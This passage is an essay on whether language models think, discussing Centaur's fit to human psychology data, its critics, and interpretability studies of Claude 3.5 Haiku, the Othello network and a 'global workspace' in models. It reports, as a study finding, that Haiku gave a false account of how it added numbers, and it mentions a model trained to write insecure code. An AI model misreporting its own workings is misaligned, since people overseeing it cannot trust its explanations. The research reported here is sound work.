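| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two-step game about magic carpets | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice between three options with unknown rewards | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems based on a law school admission test | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

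The specialised models were at some disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to one person and then predict that person's later choices, but here each model used the same settings for everybody. For the game with three options, Binz and colleagues took the settings from a game with two. The resulting score of 0.98 is only slightly better than the 1.10 from random guessing among three options. Still, Llama was also tested on these new experiments, and fine-tuning improved its predictions in every one.

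In another test, Centaur predicted the choices of players in simple economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% about artificial players with matched statistics. People who took the same test also found the artificial players harder to predict. In The New York Times (2025), Binz said this meant that Centaur "has picked up on some kind of things that are important for human cognition". That seems right if the "things" are regularities in how people choose. But a model can capture such regularities without working like a person, just as an insurer's formula can capture regularities in how people drive without working like a driver.

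Binz and colleagues say the next step for research is to translate Centaur into a unified theory of human cognition, so they don't claim that the model already is one.

### The two-step task

Much of the argument about Centaur concerns a single game, the two-step task. In the usual version, a player looking for space treasure first chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. There she trades with one of two aliens, who gives her either treasure or junk. The aliens' chances of giving treasure drift slowly, so she has to keep learning.

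Psychologists use the game to distinguish two ways of learning. A model-free learner repeats whatever paid off. After each result she adjusts the value V of her choice by a fraction α of the surprise:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 for treasure and 0 for junk. If V was 0.5 and α is 0.2, treasure raises V to 0.6. A model-based learner also uses what she knows about the rockets' routes. (The "model" in both names is this knowledge of the game, and has nothing to do with language models.) She calculates

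value of a rocket = 0.7 × V(its usual planet) + 0.3 × V(the other planet)

If the best alien on the red planet is worth 0.8 to her and the best on the blue planet 0.3, the rocket that usually flies to red is worth 0.65 and the other 0.45.

The two kinds of learner tend to choose differently after an unusual flight. Suppose a player takes the rocket that usually goes to the blue planet, but lands on the red one and finds treasure there. A model-free learner will tend to take the same rocket again, while a model-based learner will tend to switch, because the other rocket is more likely to reach the red planet.

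Some people are almost purely model-free or model-based, and others mix the two. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the game by itself, its runs showed the same range of strategies. This is better evidence of likeness than good predictions of a person's next choice, because Centaur didn't have a person's earlier choices to guide it.

### The ascription fallacy and a test with ordinary models

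In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accepted by the journal *Minds and Machines*, Matteo Da Pelo and colleagues accuse Centaur's admirers of an "ascription fallacy". People commit it when they infer from a machine's humanlike performance that it computes as humans do, and then explain its output by a theory of human thinking. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that Centaur's fit is unsurprising because its developers trained it to agree with people's choices. The fit is also compatible with many different mechanisms, a familiar problem called underdetermination.

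This is a sound warning against inferring human-like cognition from accurate prediction, but it is a weaker objection to the modest claim that Centaur has some cognition. A system's match to an output can still be evidence even if the system was trained to produce it. We train children to give the right answers in arithmetic, and their success with new sums is still evidence that they can add.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that systems without Centaur's training can predict people's choices about as well as Centaur does. They tested five general language models on 300 human decisions from the two-step task, two in each of 150 trials. Each model received a description of the game and a file with information about every trial, but wasn't fine-tuned on the psychology data.

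| System | NLL | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.58 | 56% |
| Specialised psychological model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 0.63 | 53% |

Centaur still had the best score. In an approximate statistical test, its lead was significant over four of the other five systems but not over Llama 4 Maverick (p ≈ 0.095). That isn't evidence that Centaur and Maverick are equal, especially with only 300 decisions.

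Da Pelo and colleagues warn that the scores are not strictly comparable. Centaur's score comes directly from the probabilities it assigned to 9,702 choices. They couldn't get such probabilities reliably for most of the general models, so they put each question to every model 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. They set the temperature to zero, at which a model normally picks the most likely token every time. The answers still varied somewhat, but their proportions may differ a good deal from the model's internal probabilities.

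A bigger problem is that the file listed where each rocket would fly on the current trial and which aliens would give treasure if chosen. The models were prompted to base their choices on this list, so they had the outcomes before choosing, while human players have to learn from past results. The list helps predict human choices because an alien that is about to give treasure is more likely to be one with a high chance of giving it, and players will often have learned to prefer that alien.

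When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's rewards, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, almost as bad as guessing. So the experiment doesn't show that a general model can predict people from a description of the task. It does illustrate the ascription fallacy, though perhaps not as the researchers intended, because a system given the rewards in advance can come close to Centaur's fit even though no person could play the game that way.

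### Brain activity and the choice of what to correlate

Binz and colleagues base their claim about the brain on two sets of scans. One set came from 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task while in a scanner. For each person and brain region, Binz and colleagues used linear predictivity to predict activity from Centaur's activations, fitting the predictions on two blocks of the session and testing them on a third. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's did, with a peak correlation of about 0.37.

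Binz and colleagues had not trained Centaur on brain data, so this improvement is informative, but it may have a fairly simple cause. The player's brain activity presumably varies with what she chooses and whether she wins. Fine-tuning taught Centaur to predict choices in games like this one, including the two-step task with the rocket story, and may have made choices and rewards more prominent in its activations. Any system that tracked choices and rewards well would predict some of the brain activity.

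The other scans came from five people who read 1,000 six-word sentences. For these scans, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007 on average across layers (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the improvement was not significant in any single layer. The test's main purpose was to check that fine-tuning hadn't damaged an existing match, and it hadn't. The result gives hardly any reason to think that Centaur came to process language more as people do.

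Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that high correlations with brain data are easy to get. After each choice, they had three of the general models write down a predicted activity level for each of 14 brain regions. The average correlation with real scans was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

These numbers look far better than Centaur's, but they measure something different, as Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that a region used for vision is always much more active in this task than one deep in the brain. A program that outputs 3 for the first and 0.7 for the second after every choice would get the pattern across regions roughly right. But it would not predict how either region's activity changes from trial to trial, which is what Binz and colleagues tried to do.

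The models had also seen such a pattern in their prompt, which included two examples of activity in the 14 regions, one for the choice of rocket and one for the choice of alien. We calculate a correlation of 0.89 between the two examples. A program that copied one of them after every choice could probably have scored about as well as the language models did. Da Pelo and colleagues say that part of the agreement may come from copying the example, and that the models often got the levels of activity wrong.

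Their experiment is therefore a reason to be cautious about correlations across regions, but it doesn't show that Centaur's result is easy to reproduce. The better objection to a strong reading of that result is that a linear prediction from Centaur's activations shows what information they contain, but not whether Centaur uses that information as people do.

### Predictions without the instructions

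Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the description of a task. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and altered the text in three ways. In the first version, they removed the instructions but kept the record of what the person did and what happened. In the second, they kept only the person's choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with a rule to answer J every time, regardless of the rest of the text.

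A model that followed this rule would have predicted people badly, because they often pressed other keys. Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models on all four tasks. It also did so without any instructions, and on two of the tasks even when it saw only the list of past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They report that an earlier study, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that Centaur still predicted people much better than the specialised models after the researchers removed crucial information from the instructions.

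The most damaging results come from the tests that supplied only past choices. Many people tend to repeat their last choice or to alternate, and a program can use these habits to predict their choices without knowing the task. The false instruction is a weaker test, because Centaur was trained to predict what players do, not to follow instructions. If the instructions say that a player must always press J, but the record shows her pressing other keys and collecting points, anyone predicting her next move should ignore the instructions.

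Centaur also did worse with every altered version than with the original text, which Liu and Ding accept as a sign that it is sensitive to context. Its good scores therefore come partly from using the text of the task and partly from patterns in the sequence of choices. We can't tell from the average scores in the original paper how much comes from each.

### Predicting a player and playing like one

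A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave quite differently when it makes its own choices. Suppose a player must learn which of two slot machines pays more often, and halfway through 100 rounds the better machine becomes the worse one. An ideal player might choose the first machine 50 times and then the second 50 times. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it plays by itself, it never switches machines.

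Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a game like this, with one machine paying 80% of the time and the other 20%. Centaur predicted the choices better than Llama did, but when each model played the game itself, Centaur adapted less well to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Fine-tuning had apparently improved the model's predictions but made it play worse. The choices it had to predict came from simulations of a simple learning rule, so we learn less about how closely Centaur resembles people than we would from a test with human data.

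The other two comparisons did use human data. One was a game in which people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one, since they can still use what they find out. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a specialised model, but didn't show this effect when it played on its own. The other was a card-sorting test, in which the player has to work out an unstated rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. Centaur had not been fine-tuned on this test, and it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the correct one.

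The result about exploration seems to conflict with the original paper, in which Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same game and earned a similar reward, 54.1 points compared with 52.8. Both findings could be correct, because a model can match people's average amount of exploration without exploring more when more choices remain. But psychologists designed the game to measure that adjustment, so Namazova and colleagues' test is more demanding.

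Researchers who use Centaur are more optimistic. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that models like Centaur produce data "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior", but that researchers must keep checking them against new human data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) argues that theories built from the choices of Centaur's simulated participants can generalise to people, and tests such theories on ten human experiments that weren't used to build them. A simulator could be useful for building theories even if it failed some tests, much as a flight simulator can teach landings without reproducing every kind of turbulence.

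Response times raise a similar issue. According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when they are more uncertain about a choice. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for 87% of the variance in people's response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities that Centaur assigns to the choices. If those probabilities are accurate and Hick's law holds for people, the uncertainty will predict response times whatever process produced the probabilities.

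Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In a news article for Science, O'Grady (2025) mentions critics' complaints that Centaur recalls too many digits and reacts at superhuman speed. These are strong objections to the claim that Centaur works as people do.

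### What a good predictor is useful for

Some researchers think prediction is enough for many scientific purposes. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, argue that if a model's performance matches people's, psychologists are justified in using it to predict them, and that prediction matters more than explanation for this purpose. They also warn that connecting a model's output to a human measurement requires an assumption, and that the connection may be remote. For example, researchers often assume that people take longer to read words to which a model assigns a lower probability. A close fit supports the prediction about reading times, but doesn't show whether the model explains anything about reading.

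A predictor can also help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts recommended each one. They used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to generate a possible explanation, which was that people pick the product with more recommendations and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula, which scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices contained a pattern that the formula had missed.

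They then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. People had chosen the product with fewer recommendations because a more reliable expert favoured it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. The new formula, which a reader can check line by line, explains the choices. Centaur's predictions only showed that the earlier formula had left something unexplained, and they could show this whether or not Centaur weighs experts' opinions as we do.

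### A single score for cognitive plausibility

Da Pelo and colleagues want to judge systems by more than their behaviour, and they use a score for this called the Minimal Cognitive Grid. It comes closer than the usual similarity measures to the number that the argument from the missing measure demands, because it is meant to say how cognitively plausible a system is. It has three parts:

- **Structure** (weight 0.5) is how far the system implements the mechanisms in a chosen theory of human cognition.
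- **Generality** (weight 0.25) is how many kinds of ability it covers.
- **Performance match** (weight 0.25) is how closely its accuracy, errors and response times match people's.

For the two-step task, Da Pelo and colleagues derive the structural requirements from theories of human learning and score Centaur 0 or 1 on each.

| Requirement | Weight | Centaur's mark | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
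| It learns from feedback step by step | 1/3 | 0 | Its weights don't change during the game |
| It values a first choice by where the choice is likely to lead | 1/3 | 0 | It has no explicit representation of the routes' probabilities |
| It keeps information until the outcome | 1/6 | 1 | It can look back at earlier text |
| Its memory holds only about three or four items | 1/6 | 0 | It has no such limit |

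The structural score S is the sum of the weights of the requirements that Centaur meets, which is 1/6. Da Pelo and colleagues then calculate a functional/structural ratio, with 0.01 added so that nobody ever divides by zero:

ratio = (1 − S) / (S + 0.01) = 0.833 / 0.177 ≈ 4.7

They treat a ratio of 1 as the conventional boundary between structural and merely functional models, and a higher ratio means less structural likeness. To get a number between 0 and 1, they invert the ratio and rescale it, which comes to the same thing as calculating

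1 / (1 + ratio) ≈ 0.17

The ratio makes this look like more than it is. If we substitute its definition, nearly everything cancels:

1 / (1 + (1 − S)/(S + 0.01)) = (S + 0.01) / (S + 0.01 + 1 − S) = (S + 0.01) / 1.01

So the final structural value is almost exactly S, the share of a weighted checklist that a system satisfies. Whoever chooses the requirements and scores the system against them largely determines the result.

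Centaur scores 0.375 for generality, because it covers numbers, reasoning and language but has no vision, senses or movement. Its performance match is about 0.97. The overall score is

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.97 ≈ 0.42

Centaur gets a lower performance match for predicting human choices better than a specialised psychological model does. Da Pelo and colleagues had no human score to compare with Centaur's NLL of 0.51, so they used the psychological model's, about 0.58. They calculate accuracy as 1/(1 + difference), using the absolute difference between the two scores. A system that predicted every human choice perfectly would have an NLL of 0 and an accuracy of only 1/1.58, or about 0.63.

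Centaur's better predictions also suggest that the theory behind the checklist misses some regularity in people's choices. The specialised model already combines model-free and model-based learning, which together account for two-thirds of the structural weight. A full account of how people play might add requirements to the checklist or change the existing ones.

To test how much their conclusion depends on the weights, Da Pelo and colleagues raised and lowered each one by 30%. The overall score ranged from 0.32 to 0.51, and Centaur always stayed well on the functional side of the boundary. They didn't vary the requirements or the marks, which can matter more. If we drop the requirement that memory be limited and give its weight to keeping information, S doubles to 1/3. There is a case for dropping it, because a player with an excellent memory could still learn the game in the usual way.

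The grid is most useful as a list of reasons that others can dispute one by one. Its requirements come from theories about humans, so a low score is a reason to doubt that Centaur plays the game as people do, but not to doubt that it has some cognition.

### Whether learning requires changing weights

Centaur's 0 for learning from feedback is disputable. Da Pelo and colleagues say that a system meets this requirement if each result immediately updates the estimates that guide its next choices. Centaur fails it, they say, because its weights stay frozen while it plays. But the rule for model-free learning is about the estimated value of a choice, V, and doesn't require a system to store V in its weights.

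A shopkeeper who keeps a running average of daily sales on a blackboard updates an estimate every evening, even if only the chalk marks change. Similarly, Centaur might calculate each alien's current value from the results so far and hold it in its activations. When the next result appears in the text, the activations change, and the estimate could change too.

Da Pelo and colleagues already accept something like this for memory. They give Centaur a 1 for keeping information because it can retrieve earlier parts of the text, although its weights don't change then either. If information in the text can count as remembered, they need a reason why a value calculated from the same text can't count as learned. They could answer that people's learning lasts beyond the game and changes the brain. That would justify requiring lasting change, which is a stricter requirement than updating an estimate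 from one trial to the next.

If the disputed mark were 1, S would rise from 1/6 to 1/2 and the ratio would fall from 4.7 to 0.98, just on the structural side of the boundary. The overall score would be about 0.59, higher than any that Da Pelo and colleagues got by varying the weights.

Whether Centaur deserves the mark depends on what its activations contain. Binz and colleagues' results don't show this, because a model could also predict people well by recognising familiar sequences of choices and rewards. In 2024 Can Demircan and colleagues, including Binz, studied Llama 3 70B, an earlier relative of the model behind Centaur. They reported activations that closely matched the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning, a family of rules in which each surprise adjusts an estimated value. Interfering with these activations affected the model's estimates, which suggests that it used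 them. Because this was a different model, the finding makes a 1 for Centaur more plausible but doesn't establish it. The 0 for valuing rockets by their likely destinations is open to the same challenge, since Da Pelo and colleagues inferred from Centaur's general design that it doesn't represent the routes, and did not examine its activations.

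## What can be learned inside a model without a similarity score

Researchers could find out whether Centaur represents the rockets' routes by examining its activations while it plays, and they wouldn't need to know how similar Centaur is to a person overall. If research of this kind can confirm or refute specific claims about how a model works, premise 2 of the argument from the missing measure is much less of a problem.

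### Reading information out and changing it

Researchers can examine a model's activations with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from those activations alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) illustrates this with the Othello network that Andrew Ng mentions, which was trained on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3" without any description of the board or the rules. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

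So the activations carried information about the board, but the network might not have used it. In Othello, the moves so far determine the position. If the activations merely recorded those moves, a probe that had learned the rules during its own training could have computed the position from them.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They change the pattern that the probe reads as "this square is black" to the pattern for "white", then let the rest of the network run as usual. If the network uses this pattern to keep track of the board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board; otherwise, its predictions should stay the same. Li and colleagues found that the predictions changed as expected, even for positions that no legal game can reach.

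Intervention is stronger evidence than probing because it rules out the possibility that the information is present but unused. But the intervention has to produce a particular change, since damage to almost any part of a network will change its output somehow. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that reads "I ate these" and predicts "apples". If researchers edit its representation of "these" from plural to singular, "apple" should become more likely. If "piano" became more likely instead, the edit would have disrupted the model without showing what the representation does.

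### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used both tracing and intervention in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). A single unit in a language model often does several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using 30 million "features". Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9. They then traced how features influenced one another on the way to an answer. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

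When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the trace contained two paths that ran in parallel:

| Path | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | "Add something near 57", then "something near 36 plus something near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | "Add something ending in 9", then "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the method works if the rough estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 is off by 6, so the method would give 85.

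The researchers also asked the model how it got its answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the trace for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and to add through adjustments to its weights, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

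This is strong evidence against the claim that the model adds the way it says it does. Its mistakes might not have revealed this, since an estimate that is too low and a forgotten carry both give 85. The researchers didn't need a similarity score, because they could compare the traced steps with the school method. Granger's complaint that we have no specification of human abilities doesn't apply, because the claim was about one well-specified procedure.

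The model's account was partly right. The model did combine 6 and 9, and many people also know such one-digit sums by heart. But the trace contained no carrying step. One could still exist where the trace didn't reach, since Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The study also supports the claim that the model computes such sums rather than recalling them. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical observations. The earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus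 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does, whereas a memorised date would not have changed in this way.

We don't know from this whether the method works for every pair of numbers, which is what Millière and Rathkopf would require for competence in addition. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research that shows how one might find out. Nanda and colleagues studied a smaller, simpler network that learned only modular addition, the kind we use on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones, so it had memorised the answers. Much later in training it did well on new ones too. By then it had discarded the memorised answers and was placing the numbers on a circle and adding them as angles.

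The study also doesn't show that Haiku adds differently from people. Lindsey and colleagues compared the model with the standard written methods and didn't test any people, many of whom also estimate when they add in their heads. They also warn that their traces give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successes. We can therefore draw conclusions about these cases, but not about how often the model works in such an orderly way.

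### Swapping one step for another

Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the example that Keller and Eisenmann cite, in which the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affects the answer, although the researchers also found a parallel shortcut that skips it.

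In another experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers could separately change the task from opposites to synonyms, the word from "small" to "hot", and the language of the answer. The features for the new task and the new word came from English prompts, but they also worked in the other two languages. This is some evidence against the view that models think only by association, because the model applied one operation to different words. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that going from "small" to "large" is itself an association, since we can't work out the opposite of "small" from the form of the word. Swapping the task also took six times the normal activation, which put the model in a state it would be unlikely to reach by itself.

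The poetry experiments bear on Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that a model's conclusion is only where a random walk stopped. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a planned word at that point, either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. It often rebuilt the whole line to lead up to the inserted word.

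In these cases, the planned end of the line helped determine the words before it. The text still came out one token at a time, as in the random-walk description, but that description leaves out the plan. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and planning a rhyme is much easier than planning an argument. Still, they didn't need to measure how similar the model's planning is to a poet's to refute the claim that a model never plans beyond the next word.

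### A human theory as a template

Some research on what happens inside models begins with a theory about people. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) starts from global workspace theory. According to this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel in the brain, mostly without our noticing. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an image that pops into someone's head as an example of such information, and contrasts it with the processes that control her breathing. Gurnee and colleagues study only what such information does, and take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

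They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ affects the model's final activations, at the same point in the text or later:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The researchers averaged over 1,000 texts, which separates a general readiness to say a word from the use of that word in a particular text. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a list of words that those activations tend to make the model say. For example, when the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" during the task, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

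Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and representations such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing these representations eliminated most of the improvement.

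The human theory determined much of what they looked for. They listed five properties of the information that people can consciously access:

- We can report it.
- We can call it to mind and dismiss it.
- We use it to reason step by step.
- We can apply it to many different tasks.
- It makes up only a small part of what the brain is processing.

The researchers used only the first property to find the J-space, then tested whether it had the other four. It's no surprise that representations chosen because they lead to words are reportable, so the real finding is the other four properties. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that much of the work was inspired by the version of the theory developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux. Dehaene and Naccache write in their commentary,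 *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that the report was still changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly because of their questions.

People who start with a theory may see its features everywhere. Interventions give some protection against this because their results can count against the theory. If suppressing the J-space had made no difference to complex reasoning, or had damaged fluent speech just as badly, the comparison with a workspace would have been much weaker.

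The researchers also list ways the model doesn't fit the theory. In the brain, the workspace sends information back to the specialised processes in loops, but in the model information passes through the layers in one direction. The model has no clearly separate processes for different kinds of input. It is unclear whether representations compete for a place in the J-space as sharply as the theory says they do in people. Someone who thinks loops are essential can reject the comparison for that reason, while someone who cares only about function can accept it.

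### Whether models can report their own states

The model's wrong account of its addition is only one example. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested self-reports more systematically in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights.

They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are old" and "The keys is old", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences as text:

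direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, the researchers asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and calculated how strongly its answer favoured one of them. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

Such a match isn't enough to show introspection, because similar models tend to agree anyway. Suppose model A's answers have a correlation of 0.20 with its own probabilities and 0.12 with those of an unrelated model, so that A seems to know something about itself. If its answers also have a correlation of 0.20 with the probabilities of a near-twin, which started training from different random weights, they are no more informative about A than about the twin.

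Song and colleagues therefore had to measure how similar the models were. In one definition they sorted pairs by their relationship, from near-twins to models from different families. In the other, they used the correlation between two models' direct preferences. In simplified form, their test was

match between A's answers and B's probabilities = a + b · similarity(A, B) + c · same(A, B)

where "same" is 1 if A and B are one model and 0 otherwise. Introspection would make c greater than zero. It didn't turn out that way. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a near-twin's, and no correlation between answers and probabilities was higher than 0.25. The researchers got the same result when they asked which of two words was the better continuation of a text, even for nonsense sentences with no right answer.

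So a similarity score can help answer a question about how a model works inside. This one compares models with each other in a single respect, which the researchers chose because it could offer another explanation for the result they were looking for. They didn't need to compare any model with a person or set a threshold for "similar enough".

Song and colleagues note that larger or closed models might still show introspection. Earlier studies had found signs of it. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses and found that they did this better than other models trained on the same facts. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then described its code as insecure. Song and colleagues reply that Binder's study didn't control for how similar the models were, and that the training text in Betley's may already have linked insecure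 code with descriptions of it as insecure.

Gurnee and colleagues' more recent results suggest that models can report some of their internal states, the concepts in the J-space. This is compatible with the failures, because a model might be able to name a concept it is using without being able to describe how it adds or say how probable it finds a sentence. People can also report some parts of their own thinking better than others. Most English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds better than "a red big ball", but few can explain why.

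A poor self-report is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't think, but it is a good reason not to rely on the model's account of how it works. A model that reports poorly on itself may still monitor itself. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models can't monitor their own uncertainty, but Lindsey and colleagues report signs of primitive circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the extent of its knowledge.

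### From representations to beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein use findings like these to ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They collect five conditions philosophers have set for mental representation and argue that models meet all of them.

| Condition | Evidence they give |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board from a network's activations |
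| Those states affect behaviour | Editing the board representation changes the predicted moves |
| They take part in something like ordinary reasoning | GPT-4 considers both an object's structure and its purpose when judging whether it is a mop, as people do |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | After seeing colour codes only for reds, GPT-3 could match codes to blues |
| A selective process produced them | Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce errors, much as evolution keeps useful traits |

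The evidence for ordinary reasoning seems weakest to us, because the judgements about mops are behavioural evidence, and a model could have learned them from text about household objects. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that other studies have found models of the world in language models' activations.

Beliefs and desires require dispositions to act, not just robust representations. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two views of what it takes to have them. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour.

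Some of the best evidence for either view comes from coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the tests to pass and believes that the bug is in a certain file. One objection is that the user sets its goal, and another is that each session typically starts with no memory of the last. The first seems weak, since an employee can want to finish a job that her boss gave her. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does.

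They mention two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the varying behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. They find the evidence inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number predicts many of a strong model's decisions counts in favour of stable belief, but it covers single decisions, not long plans.

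Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by giving an agent the same goal in many wordings, putting obstacles in its way, and checking whether it still pursues the goal. Representationalists could also check whether the same internal state guides it each time. Goldstein and Levinstein expect such work to settle the question more easily for representationalists, because researchers can examine everything inside a model.

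### Whether a causal role is enough

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that they have anything to do with thought, because a thermostat passes the tests of probing and intervention and doesn't think. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. We can read the temperature from the strip, and if we bend it by hand, the heating comes on as predicted.

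An intervention shows that a system uses a state, but not that using it is thinking. The philosopher Jerry Fodor therefore held that mental representations must not only have causal power but also affect behaviour in ways that fit our ordinary explanations of what people do, as when someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of their conditions, but say that language models meet them to a much higher degree.

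That reply isn't enough, because having more of something a thermostat has might still not amount to thought. The thermostat lacks flexibility. Its strip does one thing, while a person's belief that it will rain can affect what she wears, whether she waters the garden and what she tells a friend. Researchers can look for this kind of flexibility inside a model. The feature for "6 plus 9" contributes to sums, tables of observations and dates. When Claude 3.5 Haiku works out (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying "9", but they also supply the 9 for the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

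Such research can also weaken the case that a model has a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a later analysis suggesting that the Othello network uses thousands of separate rules, not a few general ones, to get from the board to its moves. They think this may make its behaviour less like that of something with a mind, even though its representation of the board has a causal role.

The sceptic may answer that no flexibility of this kind would ever be enough, but then she has to say what else thought requires.
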